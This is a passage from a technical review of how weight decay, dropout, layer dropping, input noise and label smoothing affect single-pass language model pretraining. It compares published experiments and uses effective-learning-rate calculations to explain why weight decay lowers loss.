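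Different groups, using different code and datasets, keep finding an effect in the same direction with the same unusual timing, which is the strongest argument that the effect is not due to chance.

### The conflict over the L2 penalty

D'Angelo and colleagues also replaced weight decay with an L2 penalty in the loss and saw the same improvement. They conclude that decoupling is unnecessary. Xiao found practically no improvement from a penalty. Both trained small GPT-style models on a few billion tokens of web text, so their results ought to agree.

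The most obvious possible explanation is the weight decay coefficient. D'Angelo and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$. Xiao describes the penalty on his language models as "small" but gives no number.

A coefficient of $10^{-6}$ looks negligible next to the usual weight decay of 0.1, but Adam magnifies it. Suppose that the gradient of a model with 124 million weights has a norm of 1, spread evenly. The typical gradient for one weight is then

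$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{124{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.00009$$

Adam divides everything by this number, including the pull of the penalty. A penalty with coefficient $c$ therefore acts roughly like weight decay with $\lambda = c/0.00009$:

| L2 coefficient | Roughly equivalent weight decay |
|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ (D'Angelo and colleagues) | 0.01 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ (D'Angelo and colleagues) | 0.03 |
| $10^{-4}$ (Xiao's ResNet-50) | 1.1 |

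This estimate is crude because real gradients vary greatly between weights and during training, but it shows how sensitive the result could be to the coefficient. The penalties that worked for D'Angelo and colleagues correspond to mild weight decay. If Xiao had used his ResNet-50 coefficient for the language models, the penalty would have been about ten times stronger than normal weight decay, which could easily cancel any benefit. If he had used $10^{-8}$, it would have done almost nothing. Different coefficients might therefore explain the conflict, but it is impossible to tell without knowing which one Xiao used.

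Another possible explanation would hold even if the coefficients were the same. It involves the embedding, the table at the start of a language model that turns each token into a list of numbers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for this table and the output layer, whereas Xiao keeps them separate. In a separate table, the row for a rare token gets no gradient from batches that don't contain the token. After enough of those batches, the penalty is the only recent gradient for that row, so Adam turns it into nearly a full step towards zero, however small the coefficient is.

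The constant ε in Adam's formula normally limits this effect, but Xiao set it to $10^{-20}$, which is too small to matter (PyTorch's default is $10^{-8}$). When the embedding and output layer share a matrix, every row gets some gradient at every step because the output layer scores every possible token. If Xiao's penalty covered the embedding, it may have kept erasing what his models had learned about rare words. Weight decay would not do this, because it shrinks every weight by the same small fraction. This explanation is a conjecture that one could test by sweeping the penalty's coefficient with and without the embedding included.

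Based on current evidence, an L2 penalty inside Adam can probably match weight decay with the right coefficient, but it is easier to get wrong.

### Longer runs and other optimisers

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter model on FineWeb with λ at 0, 0.1 and 0.5. They used six training lengths, from 1 billion tokens (8 tokens per parameter) to 16.8 billion (135 tokens per parameter). With AdamW, the runs without decay did much worse than those with λ = 0.1, and the difference grew as training got longer. The same was true of most of the other optimisers they tested. The best positive value of λ also depends on the length of the run.

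Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimiser first, then varied λ while keeping the learning rate fixed. This favours values of λ close to those used in tuning, so it may exaggerate the gap at λ = 0. A poorly chosen learning rate alone is less likely to explain why the gap grows with training length, unless the best rate without decay also changes with length. It may, because without decay the weights keep growing and each step changes their direction less.

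Their benchmark also offers some evidence on the L2 penalty. Signum is an optimiser that averages recent gradients and uses only the sign of the result, so every weight moves by the same amount. Semenov and colleagues found that a popular implementation, which adds the penalty to the gradient, becomes ineffective when the penalty is switched on, so they had to write a version with decoupled decay. This happens because a penalty added before the sign is taken either reverses a weight's whole step or has no effect on it. Adam reduces this problem but does not remove it.

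At a larger scale, they trained a model with 583 million parameters on 13 billion tokens (22 TPP) to find out why their results differed from an earlier comparison of AdamW with SOAP, a newer optimiser. The earlier study's code used λ of 0.01 or 0.0001 and an extra term in the loss. Raising λ to 0.1 and removing the extra term improved the results. Together with a learning rate that fell further at the end, these changes reversed which optimiser did better. Because they made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from weight decay. It does suggest that leaving weight decay near zero can lead a study to the wrong conclusion about other choices, such as which optimiser to use.

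Two versions of Muon, a newer optimiser, have been compared, each with its own tuning. Muon adjusts the update for each weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. The original version applies decay only to the embedding, the final layer and a few small parameters, so most of the weight matrices get none. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a version that applies decay to all the weights, and used it to train a model called Moonlight. Liu and colleagues cite Moonshot's own comparison, along with the Chinchilla study, as a case where the benefit of decay appears late and matters more as training scales up.

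Semenov and colleagues compared the two versions at 124, 210 and 720 million parameters. The largest models trained on about 8 to 49 billion tokens (11 to 68 TPP). Moonshot's version finished far ahead at all three sizes. Because the researchers tuned each optimiser separately, a badly chosen learning rate is a less likely explanation here than in the AdamW comparison. The two versions also set the learning rate for the weight matrices differently, so decay is not the only change, but the researchers consider decay the main reason for the improvement.

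### A one-billion-parameter model that gained nothing

The clearest evidence against a benefit from weight decay comes from Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. They mainly study diffusion language models, which learn to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a passage, but they also trained ordinary next-token models for comparison. They trained one-billion-parameter models of both kinds, with and without weight decay, on 96 billion tokens, each seen once. Neither kind benefited from weight decay, and the loss fell faster without it.

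This result deserves weight because the model is larger than any in the other comparisons that give a size, and it was trained for a long time, at 96 TPP. The other studies also found faster progress without decay in the early and middle parts of training. Unlike in those studies, the run with decay didn't pull ahead at the end. This directly contradicts Semenov and colleagues, who found that the benefit of decay increases with training length up to 135 TPP.

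The learning rate may explain the disagreement. In a separate experiment, Ni and colleagues tried three peak rates and found little difference between them, though 0.0001 did slightly better. That is a sixth of the rate in D'Angelo and colleagues' main comparison and an eighteenth of Liu and colleagues' peak rate. D'Angelo and colleagues observed that weights grow less at lower learning rates. If Ni and colleagues also used a rate near 0.0001 in their weight-decay comparison, the weights may not have grown enough without decay for decay to make much difference. Decay did have some effect, since they found that the weights grew larger without it. They don't give the value of λ for this comparison, which makes the explanation hard to test further.

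They still advise keeping weight decay, for two reasons. Large weights risk numerical trouble in bfloat16, as D'Angelo and colleagues found, and removing weight decay severely damaged an ordinary language model trained for 96 passes over the same billion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* likewise found that the best λ for repeated data was 30 times the standard value. Both repeated-data results come from data-limited training, where there is a gap to narrow.

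### A small run where less decay was better

*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32f* (Thomas, 2026) describes an experiment by an independent programmer that also seems to contradict the main finding. He trained a GPT-2-style model with 163 million parameters on 3.26 billion tokens (20 TPP) at a constant learning rate of 0.0004, and tried three values of λ.

| λ | Test loss | Share of a weight that decay alone would remove over the run |
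|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.643 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 3.692 | 73% |
| 0.337 | 3.814 | 99% |

The last column, calculated from Thomas's settings, shows how much weight decay alone would shrink a weight over about 33,000 steps. Thomas did not train a model at λ = 0, but decay had so little effect at λ = 0.01 that the run is close to one without it. Raising λ from 0.01 to the standard 0.1 increased the loss by 0.049. That is three to four times the seed variation that Liu and colleagues measured, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although Thomas ran each setting only once.

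Thomas suggests that larger models may need more decay than his, but D'Angelo and colleagues found a benefit in an even smaller model trained on almost the same number of tokens. The total strength of decay was also similar. At λ = 0.1, their settings would remove about 81% of a weight over the run. The most important difference is probably the learning rate, which fell tenfold by the end of their training but stayed constant in his. In the other studies, the run with decay is behind while the learning rate is high and catches up only as the rate falls, so training at a constant rate ends before the run with decay can catch up.

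One of his follow-up runs supports this explanation. When he repeated the λ = 0.337 run with a learning rate that rose to 0.0004 and then fell tenfold, the loss dropped from 3.814 to 3.739. The evidence is not conclusive, because he did not try the same schedule with λ = 0.01. His models also used dropout, a regulariser that he found harmful in its own right. The result suggests only that standard weight decay can hurt when the learning rate is never lowered, which is rare in serious pretraining.

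### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the comparisons in which most of the text was new to the model. "Retuned" indicates whether the run without decay had its own learning-rate search.

| Study | Parameters and tokens | Optimiser and λ | Result with decay | Retuned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Larger scale than the replication below | Adam against AdamW | Training loss about 0.02 lower, ahead only after 80% of training | Not known |
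| D'Angelo and colleagues, short passages | 124 million; 3.3 billion | AdamW; 0, 0.1, 0.3 | Lower final training loss | No |
| D'Angelo and colleagues, long passages | 124 million; 13 billion | AdamW in bfloat16; 0, 0.1, 0.3 | Lowest loss, and stable at a higher learning rate | Partly, three rates |
| Xiao | 151 million; about 3 billion | AdamW; on and off (default 0.1) | 2.952 against 2.980 | No sign of it |
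| Liu and colleagues | 124 million; FineWeb | AdamW; 0 and 0.3 | Lower final loss, after a higher one early on | No |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million; 1 to 16.8 billion | AdamW and others; 0, 0.1, 0.5 | Lower final loss for most optimisers, by more in longer runs | No |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 to 720 million; up to 49 billion | Muon, with and without decay on all weights | Much lower final loss at all three sizes | Yes, but the versions differ in other ways |
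| Ni and colleagues | 1 billion; 96 billion | On and off | No benefit | Not known |
| Thomas | 163 million; 3.26 billion | AdamW, constant rate; 0.01, 0.1, 0.337 | 3.643, 3.692 and 3.814, so more decay was worse | No |

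## Dropout and other regularisers in single-pass training

According to the underfitting argument, a regulariser should raise the loss of a model that sees its text once, yet weight decay usually lowers it by 0.02 to 0.03. Comparing weight decay with other regularisers can help explain the discrepancy, because the others act mainly by adding noise or removing capacity and have no obvious way of raising the effective learning rate. At a constant strength, nearly all of them raise the loss in single-pass training. Dropout that fades out during training does much less harm, and one form of it saves compute.

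### Why dropout has a cost

Dropout sets a random fraction $p$ of the numbers passing through a network to zero at each training step, and usually scales up the rest to keep the average the same. Because any of these numbers may be zeroed, the network should learn not to depend on any particular one. After training, the network uses all of them.

The cost is easy to calculate for a single output $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$ with target $t$ and a squared-error loss. Dropout on the inputs leaves the average of $y$ unchanged but adds variance, and the expected loss becomes

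$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

The second term resembles an L2 penalty, with each squared weight multiplied by its squared input. But normalisation cannot cancel the noise from dropout, because halving all the weights halves both the output and the noise, and rescaling them leaves their ratio unchanged. Dropout therefore disturbs the function even in scale-invariant layers, where weight decay barely changes it.

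### Fresh and repeated text, with and without dropout

Komatsuzaki trained a transformer with 45 million parameters four times, for 65,000 steps each, on sentences from news articles. Two runs made ten passes over 45 million tokens, and the other two made one pass over 450 million. One run in each pair used dropout at $p = 0.1$.

Dropout raised the loss curve, and larger values of $p$ raised it further. The single-pass run without dropout needed only about 20,000 steps to match the best loss the ten-pass runs reached in 65,000. With dropout, the model learned at about the same speed on fresh text as on repeated text. Apparently it could not memorise much, but it also gained little from new data. Komatsuzaki's advice to remove every regulariser is based mainly on results from a small model trained at 10 tokens per parameter.

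Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested larger models. They trained BERT, which fills in masked words, on a ten-billion-token sample of FineWeb. They also trained two Pythia models, which predict the next token and have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile, a mixed collection of text. They compared dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the models without dropout had the lowest loss. In a separate sweep on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds, a rate of 0.15 hurt performance less than 0.3.

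The differences extended beyond the loss:

- The Pythia models trained without dropout scored higher on BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.
- BERT without dropout did better at answering questions from the SQuAD dataset after fine-tuning, and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning itself used dropout in every case, since it makes several passes over a small dataset.
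- Changing facts stored in BERT with MEND, a method that edits the weights using gradients, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. ReFT, which edits the network's internal representations instead, showed no significant difference.

Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout makes a network store several separate copies of a fact, so an edit is more likely to miss some of them. They did not test this directly.

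The paper gives conflicting figures for how long its Pythia models trained: 1.5 million steps in one place and about 220,000 in another. At the stated batch size, the larger model would have seen either 12 billion tokens (9 per parameter) or 2 billion (about 1 per parameter). Both are well below the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, so the model was strongly underfitting, and the argument implies that dropout is most harmful in that case. All the runs used AdamW "with regularization", which presumably means weight decay, so dropout harmed models that were already trained with decay.

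### Dropout only at the start

In 2023, Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported that dropout early in training helps image classifiers that underfit. They attributed this to gradients from different batches agreeing better while the network is still changing quickly. Liu, Bauer and Manning tried applying dropout for the first 35% of training and then switching it off abruptly, but this was still worse than using no dropout.

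Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, found a small benefit when dropout fades out gradually. They trained models of about 50 million parameters on OpenWebText, a dataset large enough that the models underfit:

| Dropout schedule | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.29 |
| Falls from 0.1 to 0 over the first 5,000 steps | 2.26 |
| Falls from 0.1 to 0 over the whole run | 2.28 |
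| 0.1 for the first 5,000 steps, then none | 2.33 |
| Rises and falls in three cycles | 2.33 |
| Constant 0.1 | 2.34 |

These perplexities are far too low to be per token for such a small model, so they are probably per byte or per character. If they are per byte, the improvement from 2.29 to 2.26 would correspond to a drop of about 0.06 in per-token loss, which is more than weight decay usually gives.

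That would be a surprisingly large effect, and the evidence for it is weak.

The falling schedule and the abrupt one are identical after step 5,000, yet their runs finish 0.07 apart, more than twice the reported gain. Either an abrupt switch does lasting damage, or runs vary by about that much by chance. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Hillier and colleagues call the effect relatively weak and not yet shown to be robust.

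They also checked the 2023 explanation and found that gradients from different batches differed more with dropout, not less, especially early in training. On Simple English Wikipedia, a much smaller dataset that the model overfitted, constant dropout lowered perplexity from 2.26 to 1.88, a benefit many times larger than any they found on OpenWebText.

### Dropping whole layers

Layer dropping skips entire blocks of the network at random during training. Like dropout, it adds noise and removes capacity, but it also reduces the compute needed for each step, which matters when compute is the limiting factor.

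*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) compared methods at equal computing time, using budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a reference machine. It trained a 120-million-parameter BERT model and a T5 model on less than one pass of C4. Layer dropping gave a higher training loss than the baseline throughout, even though each of its steps took less computation. After 24 hours of training, followed by fine-tuning, T5 scored 38.0 with layer dropping and 39.5 without it on an instruction-following test, while the BERT scores hardly differed.

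The inventors of layer dropping reported good results, but they trained for 186 passes over their data. When Kaddour and colleagues shrank their dataset so that training made about 180 passes over it, the baseline overfitted, and layer dropping stopped the validation loss from rising.

Their schedule started with a drop rate of zero and increased it during training. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) found that an increasing schedule works worst. The models were trained at 20 tokens per parameter in a single pass, after the learning rate, batch size and weight decay had been tuned on a small model. The table gives validation losses for runs that all drop later layers more often than earlier ones.

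| Dropping rate during training | Compute saved | 271 million | 503 million | 906 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.294 | 2.110 | 1.953 |
| Rising from zero | 5% | 2.325 | 2.139 | 1.979 |
| Constant | 5% | 2.310 | 2.121 | 1.961 |
| Falling to zero | 5% | 2.304 | 2.110 | 1.951 |
| Constant | 10% | 2.328 | 2.132 | 1.972 |
| Falling to zero | 10% | 2.312 | 2.116 | 1.955 |
| Falling to zero | 20% | 2.361 | 2.147 | 1.983 |

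Dropping at a constant rate raised the loss at every model size. With a rate that fell during training and a 5% saving, the two larger models matched the baseline. The 906-million-parameter model's loss was 0.002 below the baseline, a difference too small to mean much.

The saved compute could go towards training a larger model. Going from 503 to 906 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 3.2 times the compute and lowers the baseline loss by 0.157. At that rate, 10% of the compute corresponds to a loss reduction of roughly 0.014. The falling schedule that saves 10% raises the largest model's loss by only 0.002, so it is better overall, while constant dropping raises it by 0.019 and is slightly worse overall. At a 20% saving, the falling schedule only breaks even.

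This is the best evidence that a regulariser other than weight decay can be useful in compute-limited training. It does not contradict the underfitting argument, because the advantage comes from each step taking less compute, not from a better fit per step. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that a falling rate may work because it gradually enlarges the network. Hillier and colleagues had tried something similar, adding neurons in a fixed order early in training, but saw no improvement.

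### Noise in the text itself

A developer can also add noise to the training text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, used BPE-dropout, which randomly splits words into different tokens each time they appear. Their 45-million-parameter models had neither weight decay nor ordinary dropout, so nothing else was regularising them. They varied the number of passes and measured the loss in bits per byte:

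| Passes over the data | Change in loss from BPE-dropout |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

The same noise hurts on fresh text and helps a great deal on heavily repeated text, which is consistent with the argument. In single-pass training, it raises the usual per-token loss by about 0.06 to 0.07, at four to five bytes per token. Part of this increase may come from a mismatch between training and testing, since the test text always used the standard token splits. Switching the noise off for the last 20% of training removed 0.015 of the 0.021 increase in loss per byte, another case where early noise does less harm than constant noise.

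Other recent work on noisy inputs mostly concerns repeated data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced random input tokens in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) masked random input tokens in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Both methods lowered validation loss over many passes, but neither result shows how the same noise would affect single-pass training.

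### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target that the model learns to predict. Instead of giving the correct next token a probability of 1, it gives that token $1-\beta$ and spreads the remaining $\beta$ evenly over the whole vocabulary of $V$ tokens. If the true probabilities are $p$, a model that learns this target perfectly will predict

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p + \frac{\beta}{V}$$

Its loss on real text is then higher than that of a perfect model by

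$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right] \le \log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

For the common choice $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on the increase in loss from label smoothing is 0.105. The actual increase is close to this limit, and so several times the gain from weight decay, whenever the likely tokens have probabilities far above $\beta/V$, which is 0.000002 for a vocabulary of 50,000. A real model never learns the target perfectly, so smoothing could still affect training in ways this calculation misses.

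Few experiments have tested this. Recent studies of label smoothing in language models mostly concern fine-tuning. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that label smoothing with $\beta = 0.1$ brings a fine-tuned model's confidence closer to its accuracy without reducing that accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also studies label smoothing during fine-tuning. Neither measures its effect on single-pass pretraining loss.

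### Why weight decay is the exception

The underfitting argument fits the results for the methods it was meant to cover. Constant dropout, constant layer dropping and random re-tokenising all raise the loss on fresh text, and all three help when the data repeats often enough. If single-pass models needed regularising, dropout should help them too, so this is unlikely to be why weight decay lowers their loss.

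Tuning runs by Elhoushi and colleagues also suggest that layer dropout doesn't do the same job as weight decay. If it did, a model with more dropout should need less decay. In their 271-million-parameter model, however, the best λ stayed about the same across most dropout rates once they scaled the surviving layers to compensate for the missing ones.

The strengths of dropout and weight decay cannot be compared directly, because a value of 0.1 means something different for each. Very mild dropout might be harmless, but none of these experiments found a constant dropout rate that clearly helped on fresh text, whereas constant weight decay at ordinary strengths often does.

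As with dropout, the timing of weight decay matters. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) compares no decay, the best constant decay and decay during only the first 10% of training. The final losses were, in that order, 3.3869, 3.3779 and 3.3708 for a model with 162 million parameters, and 3.0537, 3.0462 and 3.0287 for one with 405 million. Early decay gave a lower loss than constant decay, although it stopped long before training ended. If decay worked by restraining the final weights, it should have lost much of its effect by then, so it probably helps by changing the training steps that follow.

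## Experiments that reproduce the effect by changing the learning rate

The leading explanation for why weight decay helps is that it keeps the weights small, so each update changes them by a larger fraction. If this is right, a model trained without decay should reach the same loss if its learning rate rises enough to offset its larger weights. Two groups have tested this, and both found that almost the whole loss curve matched. The curves no longer matched when one of the groups trained in 16-bit precision.

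### How large the weights become

A short calculation by Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, shows how much difference decay should make. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so suppose that every update changes each weight by about $\eta$. Suppose also that the updates are unrelated to one another and to the current weights. They are then at right angles to the weights on average, so by Pythagoras the squares add up. If $\rho$ is the typical (root-mean-square) size of a weight, then

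$$\rho_{t+1}^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\rho_t^2 + \eta^2$$

The first term is the shrinkage from decay and the second is the growth from the update. For small $\eta\lambda$ the shrinkage removes about $2\eta\lambda\rho^2$ per step, which balances the growth when $2\eta\lambda\rho^2 = \eta^2$. This gives

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{\rho} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

The ratio $\eta/\rho$ is the relative step, the size of an update as a fraction of the weights. For a matrix with $n$ entries, $\lVert W\rVert = \rho\sqrt{n}$, so the relative step is the effective learning rate $\eta/\lVert W\rVert$ multiplied by the constant $\sqrt{n}$.

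With a constant $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights settle near 0.07 and each step changes them by about 1.4%. Without decay, they keep growing according to $\rho_t^2 = \rho_0^2 + t\eta^2$. The table compares the two cases for weights that start at 0.02, the value D'Angelo and colleagues used for GPT-2.

| Step | Weight size, λ = 0.1 | Relative step | Weight size, λ = 0 | Relative step |
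|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 5.0% | 0.020 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 2.8% | 0.037 | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 1.5% | 0.102 | 1.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.071 | 1.4% | 0.22 | 0.45% |

The relative step is almost the same in the two runs at first, but by the end it is three times as large with decay. Over all 50,000 steps, the relative steps add up to about 770 with decay and 410 without, so decay nearly doubles the total movement relative to the size of the weights.

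The weights approach their balance over roughly $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 5,000 in this example and would be 50,000 at a learning rate of 0.0001. After 50,000 steps at that lower rate, the weights would have reached about 0.03 without decay and 0.022 with it, so decay would make the relative step only 1.4 times as large. If Ni and colleagues trained their one-billion-parameter model at a rate near 0.0001, this supports the explanation suggested earlier for why it gained nothing from decay.

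### Why a higher peak rate is not enough

Most of the comparisons of training with and without decay used the same learning rate for both runs, so a higher rate might have rescued the run without decay. According to the calculation, it would have made little difference. Once growth has swamped the starting size, weights without decay have a typical size of $\eta\sqrt{t}$, and the relative step is

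$$\frac{\eta}{\eta\sqrt{t}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}$$

The learning rate cancels out of the relative step, which is the size of an update divided by the size of the weights. Raising the rate tenfold makes both ten times as large, so the relative step after 50,000 steps is still about 0.45%.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues measured this in one layer of a LLaMA-style language model. Without decay, runs with very different peak learning rates ended up with similar relative steps. They also swept the learning rate for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens (20 TPP), and the best run without decay finished with a slightly higher loss than the best run with it. This matters because each side had its own best peak rate, which few of the earlier comparisons allowed. Ni and colleagues found no benefit from decay at the same model size, but they trained on about five times as many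 tokens.

To imitate decay, the learning rate has to rise during training. Take a scale-invariant matrix, an optimiser whose update $u_t$ does not depend on the size of the gradient, and write $a = 1-\eta\lambda$. The update with decay is $w_{t+1} = a\,w_t - \eta u_t$. Dividing both sides by $a^{t+1}$ gives

$$\frac{w_{t+1}}{a^{t+1}} = \frac{w_t}{a^t} - \frac{\eta}{a^{t+1}}\,u_t$$

The rescaled weights $w_t/a^t$ point in the same direction as the original ones, so the network computes the same function. Their update rule has no weight decay, and its learning rate grows by a factor of $1/a$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the growth is 0.01% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 150 over 50,000 steps. A run without decay would therefore have to finish at a learning rate of about 0.15 to match a run with decay and a constant learning rate of 0.001.

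### What the calculation leaves out

The most obvious omission is momentum. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, include it and find a relative step of

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

At the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the extra factor is 0.23, so the 1.4% in the example becomes 0.32%. Each step is shorter because it averages several unrelated gradients. The weights still settle near 0.07 because successive steps now point in similar directions and add up. Momentum shortens the steps of a run without decay by the same factor, so the threefold difference remains.

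The formula also omits effects that are harder to correct for. Real gradients are correlated between steps because training has a consistent direction as well as noise. Early in training, their size can change too fast for Adam's running average to reflect. Learning rates usually vary, and language models are only partly scale invariant. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues report that weights in real training often stabilise near the predicted size but get there sooner than the formula implies.

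The predictions nevertheless hold up well in language models. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, trained one model with $\eta = 0.002$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ and another with $\eta = 0.004$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Both have the same product $\eta\lambda$, so the relative step should be the same, but the second model's weights should be twice as large. The training losses nearly coincided, and the measured attention matrices were about twice as large in the second model. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the attention weights grew during warmup and shrank again as the learning rate fell, as $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$ implies.

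The formula also helps explain why decoupled decay can do better than an L2 penalty inside Adam. Because $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ does not depend on the size of the gradient, every matrix tends towards the same relative step under AdamW. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi show that with an L2 penalty the relative step does depend on the gradient, so weights rotate faster in some parts of the network than in others. They attribute part of AdamW's advantage to this difference. They also built optimisers that set the rotation of each neuron's weights directly, which gave the benefits of decay with much less need for warmup.

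### Copying the effective learning rate

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the account in GPT-2 small. They recorded the effective learning rate $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$ in their runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, then trained without decay, setting the learning rate at each step to match the recorded effective rate. With 32-bit numbers, the loss curves matched those of the runs with decay throughout training, including the higher loss early on and the lower loss at the end.

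Matching the ratio for plain SGD instead, $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$, made training diverge (the loss shot up) very early, even in 32-bit precision. So raising the learning rate late in training is not enough by itself to reproduce the effect.

They showed the agreement as overlapping curves but did not measure the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues measured it in two kinds of experiment.

In the first kind of experiment, Liu and colleagues used no weight decay. They chose a schedule for the effective learning rate and produced it with several different learning-rate schedules. One was a standard schedule, and in the others the learning rate rose steadily, fell steadily or oscillated. After every step, they rescaled the weight matrices to keep the effective learning rate on schedule.

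They made 26 such comparisons, using models with 124 million to about one billion parameters, three optimisers (AdamW, Muon and Signum) and three collections of web text. Some of the models used a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token, or a more efficient form of attention. They measured the error as the average gap between two loss curves, as they did for random seeds. The median error was 0.0025, and the error was below 0.005 in every comparison, well under the 0.011 to 0.016 from changing the seed. For the one-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.0020.

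These comparisons are strong evidence that the loss depends on the ratio of learning rate to weight size and hardly at all on either one separately. Liu and colleagues had rescaled the weights by hand, so they also tested weight decay itself. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with λ = 0.1, then trained it again with λ = 0, adjusting only the learning rate and letting the weights grow. The error was 0.0048. The adjusted learning rate rose through most of training to about 0.04, more than 20 times the usual peak of 0.0018 for this model in their experiments.

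They also did the reverse, lowering the learning rate of a run with decay to match the effective rate of a run without it. The loss then followed that of the run without decay. Decay still shrank the weights at every step, but made little difference to the loss once it no longer raised the effective learning rate.

An error of 0.0048 is between a sixth and a quarter of the usual 0.02 to 0.03 gain from weight decay. The error is averaged over the whole run and counts gaps in both directions, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain the effective learning rate leaves unexplained. It still suggests that any other effect of decay on the loss is small. The main uncertainty is whether this holds at other scales, since both groups matched runs with and without decay only in models of 124 million parameters.

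Some related evidence comes from OLMo 2, an openly published language model whose developers exempted the embedding table from decay. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) reports that the table keeps growing during pretraining, so a fixed learning rate produces smaller and smaller steps relative to the table's size. This is one reason later versions of the model do worse when they have to learn a new table on a fixed budget. Dividing an early version's learning rate by the growth factor reproduced this part of the effect to within about 0.04 in loss. This margin is larger than the whole pretraining gain from decay, so the result supports the mechanism but is far less precise than the other tests.

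### What makes the match worse

The match depends on the network's normalisation. The average error Liu and colleagues reported rose to 0.0052 when they removed QK-Norm, the normalisation inside the attention layers, and to 0.0184 when they also fixed the gains, the adjustable multipliers in the remaining normalisation layers (see the section on theory).

Fixing the gains also weakened the match between runs with and without decay. The loss curves then stayed roughly 0.01 apart, whichever run was the target. That gap is a third to a half of the usual benefit from decay, so the effective learning rate explains that benefit much less completely when the gains are fixed. This matters little in practice, because language models normally have trainable gains.

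GPT-2 has no QK-Norm, so the match that D'Angelo and colleagues found may have been off by about 0.005 or more. A gap of 0.005 would be hard to see in their plots.

The match also depends on how quickly the weight size changes. Liu and colleagues multiplied the learning rate and the weight size by the same oscillating factor, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and left their ratio unchanged. The error was 0.0028 with two oscillations over the run and 0.0075 with 32. The loss rose and fell in time with the oscillations but did not drift away from the reference. The network apparently takes some time to adjust to weights of a new size, and the trainable gains may help it adjust, but the mechanism is unknown. Weight decay changes the weight size gradually, so it falls in the range where the match works well.

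### Why the run with decay is behind until late

A higher effective learning rate makes faster progress but also adds more noise. D'Angelo and colleagues illustrate this with a standard bound for SGD on a linear least-squares problem, in which the excess loss after $t$ steps is at most roughly

$$(1-\eta\mu)^t\,\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2 \;+\; \eta\sigma^2$$

The first term, the bias, is what remains of the initial distance to the optimum $w^*$, and it shrinks faster at a higher learning rate. The second term, the variance, comes from gradient noise and increases with the learning rate. Here $\mu$ is the lowest curvature of the loss, and $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the gradient noise.

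For example, suppose the initial squared distance is 1, $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\sigma^2$ is 2. A run at $\eta = 0.1$ represents training with decay, and a run at $\eta = 0.05$ represents training without it. After 500 steps, both learning rates drop to a tenth of their initial values. The variance soon falls in proportion, and for simplicity we assume the bias stays the same.

| | Bias | Variance | Total |
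|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rate, step 500 | 0.007 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| Lower rate, step 500 | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.182 |
| Higher rate, after the drop | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| Lower rate, after the drop | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.092 |

At step 500, the run with the higher learning rate has made much more progress, but noise makes its total loss higher than the other run's. When the learning rates fall, most of the noise disappears and this run's loss is clearly lower.

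Wen and colleagues describe the same thing by comparing the loss landscape to a river in a steep valley. Noise pushes the model up the valley sides, which raises the loss, while lasting progress comes from moving along the river. Larger steps push the model higher but also carry it further downstream, and it settles back to the river when the learning rate falls.

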